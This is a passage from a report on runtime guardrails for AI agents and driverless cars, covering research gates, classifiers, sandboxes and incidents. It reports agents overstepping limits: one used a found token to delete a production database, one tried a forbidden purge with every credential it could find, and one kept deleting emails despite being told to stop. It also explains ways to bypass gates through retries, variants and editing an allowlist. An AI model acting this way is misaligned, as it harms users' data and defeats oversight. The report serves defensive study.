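| AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded | 56.2% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| | User tasks completed | 26.9% | 20.8% | 42.8% |
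| Agent Security Bench, direct | Attacks that succeeded | 82.3% | 5.5% | 6.8% |
| | User tasks completed | 12.5% | 2.8% | 18.9% |
| Agent Security Bench, indirect | Attacks that succeeded | 80.0% | 5.5% | 6.2% |
| | User tasks completed | 48.0% | 46.6% | 49.0% |

Advice restored the lost task success and preserved nearly all of the protection. On AgentDojo, the agent with advice even did better than the agent with no guardrail, probably because it wasted fewer steps on the attacker's goals. But giving the agent a second chance made it slightly less safe than the version without advice in all eight comparisons, which covered two agents on four tests, including one of openly harmful requests.

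The content of the advice also mattered. With a second agent, based on the open model Qwen2.5-14B, indirect attacks succeeded 7% of the time when the agent received the full analysis and 26% when it received only the safety rating. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes don't take the feedback into account. Protection that depends on how the agent responds to advice is therefore weaker than a gate that blocks the call regardless of what the agent does next.

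The advice gave the agent 36% more text to read with GPT-4o and 89% more with Qwen, but the average number of steps fell with both. Each check took about 1.4 seconds. The experiment covered tool calls and the requests behind them, and the guardrail did not measure the environment independently.

### Executable checks, a judge and a limited number of revisions

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a gate that combines fixed and learned checks. It examines proposed calls that change data and attempts to hand the user over to a human or give up. Before deployment, a language model turns the written policy into short programs and yes-or-no questions. At run time, the programs check facts in the tool records, such as dates and amounts. A decision model called Kev answers the questions that depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for this change.

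For a data-changing call, an answer counts as "no" only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. If a program finds a violation or the answers fail the policy's rule, JevAct discards the proposal and returns the reasons. The agent gets two chances to revise a data-changing call and one to revise a handover.

The largest gains came in a simulated telephone company, where the agent guides customers through repairs and often gives up too early. All eight models tested there improved, and the share of tasks the agent completed successfully in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. The gain disappeared when a different language model played the customer, so it may depend on how the simulated customer responds.

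On the airline tasks, that share rose for four models and fell for two. A single run of the 50 tasks with GPT-4.1 suggests which parts of the gate matter:

| Gate | Tasks completed | Proposals sent back per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | – |
| Programs and Kev | 72% | 0.38 |
| Programs only | 68% | 0.28 |
| Kev's questions only | 57% | 0.29 |
| Every data-changing call sent back once | 50% | 1.00 |

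The fixed programs account for most of the gain, and simply asking GPT-4.1 to reconsider did not improve results. But for gpt-oss-120b, an open model, sending calls back at random worked as well as the full gate, so a second attempt may have helped that model more than the reasons for sending a call back.

JevAct added little cost. In the airline tests with GPT-4.1, Kev cost about $0.0017 per task, compared with $0.0231 when GPT-4.1 was the judge. In the telephone tests, GPT-4.1 read 28% more text as the agent.

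None of this measures safety directly, because *Think Before You Act* gives no rate of policy violations in live runs. In an offline test on 260 airline calls, Kev's questions caught 32 of the 101 incorrect calls and wrongly flagged 2 of the 159 correct ones. At least 42 of the incorrect calls violated nothing that the questions checked. The questions covered the airline's policy but not what the customer had requested.

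The revision limit also weakens the gate. After two rejected calls, the third proposal runs without a check. This prevents endless blocking in a benchmark, but a persistent agent always gets through. A boundary check would instead need to switch to the fallback once the revisions run out. It would also have to treat a handover to a human as a safe outcome, whereas JevAct's handover check is meant to prevent early handovers.

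### Repeated repair against fixed constraints

*Harness as an Asset* (Zhang, 2026) uses fixed checks to drive a series of repairs. In the Convergent AI Agent Framework (CAAF), a language model drafts the parameters of an engineering design. Ordinary code tests each constraint and returns a pass or a failure with the exact numbers. Another call to a language model turns a failure into an instruction, such as "set the speed to at most 55 km/h". Parameters that pass become read-only, so later repairs can't change them.

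In one test, a car is travelling at 120 km/h when heavy rain cuts its sensor range to 30 metres, and the design has to specify the car's speed five seconds later. The car must slow to 55 km/h or less to stop within the visible distance, but stay at 84 km/h or more to avoid braking too hard for the traffic behind. No speed satisfies both constraints, so the correct response is to report the contradiction. A second test, on a chemical reactor, had seven constraints, three of which could not all be met at once.

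| System | Contradiction reported, car | Contradiction reported, reactor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini with a hint to look for a contradiction | 50% | 65% |
| Two models debating | 0% | 0% |
| One model checking another | 0% | 0% |
| One model that can call the fixed checks | 85% | 95% |
| CAAF | 100% | 100% |

The fixed checks produced most of the improvement. More rounds of criticism between models produced no improvement in 80 runs. But the comparison favours CAAF because it has a built-in way to report that a task is impossible, and the hint alone raised the larger GPT-4o from 0% to 90% on the car problem.

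These results show that CAAF can detect an impossible task, but they barely test repeated repair. In a solvable version of the car problem, with a sensor range of 90 metres, all 20 runs chose a valid speed at the first attempt. The locking rule might also prevent a repair when two constraints share a parameter. In the solvable version, a first draft of 55 km/h would pass the stopping test but fail the braking test. If CAAF then locked the speed, it could never reach the valid range, which starts at 84 km/h.

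A CAAF run cost $0.0027, compared with $0.0006 for GPT-4o-mini alone. The evidence comes from designs on paper, which no agent acted on. These conditions suit repeated repair because a rejected draft harms nobody.

### Variants of a blocked action

SecureGARD classes each call as ready, waiting or forbidden. After a "waiting" verdict, an explanation lets the agent supply the missing fact. When Xiong and colleagues removed this step, the share of completed tasks fell by 8.3 percentage points without attacks and 9.8 points with them. No attack succeeded in either version.

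But an agent that learns why a proposal failed may also look for another way to do the same thing. Xiong and colleagues traced 477 attacked runs and found 38 in which the agent proposed an action that served the attacker. The gate rejected or delayed such an action in 13 runs, and such an action was carried out in 26. At least one run is in both counts because, as they explain, a later proposal can get through after an earlier one fails. None of these actions completed an attack. Ray's live tests also included attacks that succeeded only when a gate was present, although chance may explain some of them.

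Zhang shows the pattern more clearly, and without an attacker. In a simpler loop than CAAF, GPT-4o-mini received the fixed checker's error message after each proposed speed that failed. In all 20 runs it kept proposing forbidden speeds for five rounds, mostly switching between 55 and 84 km/h, as each message led it to satisfy one rule by breaking the other.

Retries matter most when the gate can miss a violation. If it misses each new variant with probability m, independently, the chance that at least one of k variants gets through is

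1 − (1 − m)^k.

If a semantic guardrail has a 10% miss rate, five independent variants of a prohibited request have a 41% chance of getting at least one through. In practice, variants resemble one another, so the chance could be lower, or it could be higher if the agent uses each explanation to improve its next attempt. A spending cap doesn't have this weakness, because rewording a request doesn't change the amount, provided the gate identifies the recipient correctly.

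The explanation can show the agent how to bypass a check. Suppose a boundary check blocks the migration and reports that the server is not on the list of test servers. The agent could stop and ask the engineer to correct the connection. If it has write access to the list, it could instead add the production server and try again.

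## Evidence from aircraft, driverless cars and deployed agents

Records from systems in use cover real conditions, including events too rare to appear in most experiments. They rarely include a control group, and the company that runs a system usually decides which figures to publish. The evidence from aircraft and driverless cars is about the vehicle and its environment and involves no LLM agent. The evidence from coding agents is mostly about tool calls.

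### A verified backup for an unverified controller

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which lets engineers run control software that they can't fully verify. That software stays in control as long as a simple, verified backup controller could still return the system to safety. A switching rule checks this condition many times a second. Aviation engineers call the general approach runtime assurance.

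Let R be the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe. At each step, the switching rule computes which states the system could reach before the next test. If they are all in R, the main controller continues. Otherwise, the backup takes over while it can still keep the system safe. The safety argument depends on R, the backup and the switching rule, so engineers don't have to prove anything about the main controller.

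R can include conditions outside the ODD. A car driving slowly across an empty car park where nobody has tested it is outside its ODD but probably inside R, because it can brake. Simplex would let the car continue, while a boundary check would stop it.

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second. Its automatic recovery takes half a second to start and then slows the descent by 40 metres per second every second. The height it loses is

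100 × 0.5 + 100² / (2 × 40) = 175 metres.

The backup therefore has to take over before the aircraft descends to 175 metres above the ground plus a safety margin. If the terrain map puts the ground 50 metres too low, the recovery starts 50 metres closer to the ground than intended.

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service on F-16 fighters since 2014, works on this principle. The "unverified controller" is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious after a hard turn. A computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery and compares it with a stored terrain map. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g and returns control to the pilot. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving about ten F-16s and slightly more pilots, since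 some F-16s have two seats.

A nuisance activation is a recovery that the pilot didn't need. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and they would want to switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The designers therefore ranked their requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and only then avoid collisions. Auto GCAS waits until an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already. This reduces nuisance activations but leaves less room for errors in the map or the aircraft's position. An operator would also need to know how often nuisance activations occur, which can't be inferred from the number of saves.

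These saves are unusually good field evidence because flight recorders show the aircraft's path before the recovery. If the pilot was unconscious and the aircraft was diving at the ground, it would almost certainly have crashed without the system. But when a permission system blocks a coding agent's command, often nobody knows whether the command would have done harm.

Auto GCAS also solves an easier problem than a gate on an LLM agent does. It needs only a few measurements and a terrain map, and one manoeuvre works in nearly every emergency. A software agent has no single recovery action that works so widely. For the database agent in the earlier example, R would contain the states from which a tested rollback could still restore service, and engineers would have to identify those states for each kind of migration.

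### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Companies and regulators enforce written limits on the conditions in which driverless taxis may operate, called the operational design domain (ODD). California requires a company to state its ODD when it applies for a permit, and to certify that its cars can't drive themselves outside it. On 11 November 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, from freeways they had previously been allowed to use.

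On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The department called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas of the country where it had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

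There are three possible explanations for a car entering a closed lane. The closure may be outside the stated ODD, the car may fail to detect it, or the car may detect it and respond badly. An earlier recall helps to tell them apart. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing by Waymo to the US road-safety regulator, gives causes for the incidents in the spring:

| Date in 2026 | Incident | Published cause |
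|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, in six events | The cars did not recognise the signs |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | The cars gave priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both |
| 5 November | Three cars entered a closure on Route 101 | None in the regulator's statement |
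| 6 November | One car tried to pass police vehicles on Highway 280 | None in the regulator's statement |

The freeways themselves were inside the permitted domain in all four cases, and the recall filing doesn't describe construction closures as excluded from the ODD. The cars didn't detect the April closures, and in the May incidents detection, handling or both failed. The published statements don't establish which kind of failure occurred in November. The car on Highway 280 presumably detected the police vehicles, since it tried to drive around them, but it may not have recognised that they were stopping traffic on purpose.

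A boundary check that relied on the same perception system could not have prevented the April incidents, because the system's state estimate would have shown an open road. The check would have needed another source, such as a list of planned closures. Waymo's remedy in June included better identification of planned construction zones, along with improved recognition and lower speeds when a car might be inside a zone.

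The May incidents are harder to fix with a simple rule. A ban on entering coned-off lanes might have kept the cars out if they had recognised the cones. But an absolute ban could cause a collision by stopping a car from entering the lane to avoid one. The safer response would depend on who was working behind the cones.

A Waymo recall over flooded roads is a clearer example of a system detecting a hazard but responding badly. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected the flooded lane and slowed down but didn't stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted its operations with tighter weather limits (NHTSA, 2026).

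Closed-lane incidents on freeways continued after the June software update. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo issued two recalls in November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, and Waymo had already corrected that software. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and by 30 November Waymo still had no fix beyond keeping its cars off freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* quotes Waymo's description of the freeway recall, that a car may "inadvertently enter" a closed lane, which doesn't identify the cause.

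An operational design domain that excludes freeways is narrower and much easier to enforce. A car has to recognise cones, signs and police tactics to detect a closed lane, but it can identify a freeway from a map alone. However, the restriction also rules out all the freeway trips that Waymo's cars would have handled well.

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports Waymo's finding that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. That comparison can't reveal the closed-lane problem, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in those incidents. It also compares the whole driving system with people, so it doesn't measure how much safety the ODD checks add. An operator needs to count departures from the ODD as well as crashes, since a car can leave its ODD many times without crashing.

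### Sandboxes and classifiers for coding agents

Developers of coding agents have published more about their permission systems than most other companies that deploy agents. OpenAI's Codex relies first on a sandbox, an isolated area where the operating system limits what a program can access. By default, Codex can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands, but it can't use the network. It has to request approval for anything else.

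*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second model that reviews these requests in place of the user. The paper illustrates its use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

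The sandbox sets a fixed limit on where the agent can act, whatever the agent's reason for acting, but it doesn't compare conditions with an ODD. In the migration example, a sandbox without network access would block the agent from both the production database and the real test database. Once a user or reviewer approved the connection, the sandbox couldn't distinguish one server from the other.

Anthropic's Claude Code depends more on a classifier. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which fixed rules allow edits inside the project folder and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. The classifier, itself a model, checks everything else, including shell commands. It allows most of these actions after a quick first pass and reasons step by step only about the ones flagged in that pass.

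The first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. Adding the second pass reduced this to 0.4%, but it also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its authority. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both passes could be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Checking the state of the server wouldn't correct such a miss, because the error is in interpreting the request.

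Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. Its rate of misses was far higher there:

| System and test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, employees' tool calls | – | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, 52 real overreaching actions | 17% | – |
| Claude Code, 1,000 synthetic data thefts | 5.7% | – |
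| Codex, synthetic overreaching actions | 9.7% | – |
| Codex, synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | – |
| Claude Code, ambiguous tasks, all state-changing actions | 81.0% | – |
| Claude Code, ambiguous tasks, actions the classifier judged | 70.3% | 31.9% |

These rates can't be used to rank the products, because each test used different actions. The gap between 17% and 81% comes partly from the ambiguous requests and partly from actions the classifier never checked. Of the 253 state-changing actions that Ji and colleagues studied, 36.8% never reached the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project. When an agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting old files, it often edited the file that recorded their status, which had the same effect.

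In later tests of whole systems by Yang and colleagues, which used the original, ambiguous requests, 10% of tasks in Claude Code, 19% in Qwen Code and 42% in Codex ended with changes outside the permitted scope. Agents proposed an out-of-scope action for at most 3% of requests that named the target directly, compared with 31% to 75% of the broadest requests.

### Classifiers compared with human approval

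Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%.

Human review would have added little to auto mode here, since the testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that it missed. They also became less careful over time, blocking about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But they were working in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk. A database administrator reviewing a single production change would probably be more careful, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes production changes.

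Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions with auto mode. This is weaker evidence that auto mode prevents harm, because users chose their own mode and the figures cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto-mode sessions, for example, the overall rate of harmful sessions would be higher with auto mode, at 7.2 per 100,000 compared with 6.3. A model also graded the sessions, which all came from accounts that had agreed to share data.

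In an outside test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average when the models ran without permission checks, so it is hard to measure how much the classifier contributed. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, separately looked for weaknesses in the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened it, its miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

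These company-run tests matter because many people now depend on the system. By 12 November, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Adding facts about the environment

Auto mode's classifier originally received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic left out tool outputs because attackers can hide instructions in them. Without the outputs, the classifier can have trouble identifying a target, as in the job-cancellation test by Yang and colleagues. Anthropic's internal incident log includes attempted migrations against a production database, similar to the migration example.

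Anthropic has since added some checks of the agent's environment. The classifier now receives the repository's current status before the agent runs a command that could discard uncommitted work. Before a push, the system also checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. These partial boundary checks supply facts to a learned guardrail, and a fixed rule could use the same facts. Neither tests whether anyone has evaluated the agent under the current conditions.

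*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further with Caper, a system that runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. A cleanup command may delete temporary files in one project and the entire source code in another, because its effect depends on the project's build file. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command with networking disabled and records what changes. A language model then compares those changes with the user's task. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot.

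One experiment used 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems, including auto mode. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. This experiment concerns the effects of tool calls in a particular workspace. Caper can't rehearse a command whose important effects occur on a server that the sandbox can't reach.

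Some decisions don't need a classifier. Mui's *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* describes a Salesforce test in which an engineer typed "my very valid and very verified email" to a refund agent. The agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared the refund. Salesforce now requires a verification function to return success before the workflow can reach a refund. The company gives no error rates, but the identity check is more reliable because the customer's wording no longer affects it.

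### A production database deleted in nine seconds

Two incidents in 2026 became widely known because the people affected described them publicly. Such accounts contain details that aggregate figures leave out, but they are a selective sample. People rarely publicise near misses, and nobody knows how many similar runs ended well. An agent's explanation afterwards is also weak evidence, because it is newly generated text and not a record of why the agent acted.

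In April, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent ran in the code editor Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the founder, Jer Crane, it was working in a staging environment, a copy for testing, when it had a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the production data, and the backups were stored with it.

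A semantic guardrail could have stopped this call until the user approved it, even without information about which environment the volume belonged to. Nobody had asked the agent to delete a volume, and the token came from outside its task. Anthropic says its auto mode is designed to block both searching for other credentials and irreversible destruction, although Cursor was not using auto mode.

A boundary check could also have prevented the deletion if it had queried Railway to find out which environment used the volume. The agent had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, so a check based on the agent's description would have repeated the error. The check would also have needed to cover direct web requests, because the agent didn't use a dedicated database tool. A token limited to the staging environment would have been simpler and would have blocked the deletion whatever the agent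 assumed.

The agent had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked, but these were not enough to stop it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an experiment with coding agents, where one agent tried to call a forbidden purge function with every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. A fixed gate blocked it seven times. Such attempts were uncommon, and the gate denied requests in only 5 of 90 steps.

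Feedback came too late to prevent the deletion because Railway's system reported success only after removing the volume. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, later said that the company had recovered the data and changed the function so that deletions take effect after a delay. The delay leaves time for feedback to prevent data loss, whether an agent or a person made the mistake.

### An inbox deleted after a lost instruction

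In February, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to wait for her approval before acting. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to a user's accounts. The setup had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the software shortened the agent's history to make room for more text. By her account, this removed the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk.

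A fixed rule on tool calls could have prevented this by checking one stored fact, whether Yue had approved the deletion. That fact would have to be stored outside the model's context, where shortening the history couldn't remove it. A learned guardrail would have had the information it needed if it received her original messages, as Claude Code's guardrail receives the user's. If it received only the shortened history, it would have been missing the same information as the agent.

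A boundary check might also have helped, because the agent had left the conditions in which Yue had tested it. A program can easily count the messages in an inbox or detect that the software has shortened the history. But somebody would have had to include one of these conditions in the ODD beforehand, and inbox size may not have seemed important until it caused the failure. A limit based on the test inbox would also have blocked the agent from many large inboxes it could have handled.

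Yue noticed the deletions while they were happening and sent messages from her phone telling the agent to stop. It continued until she reached her computer and ended the program. Her feedback was correct, but it reached the model only as more text. A stop button that cut off the agent's access to the mailbox would have worked whether or not the model followed her instructions, but the first emails would already have been deleted.
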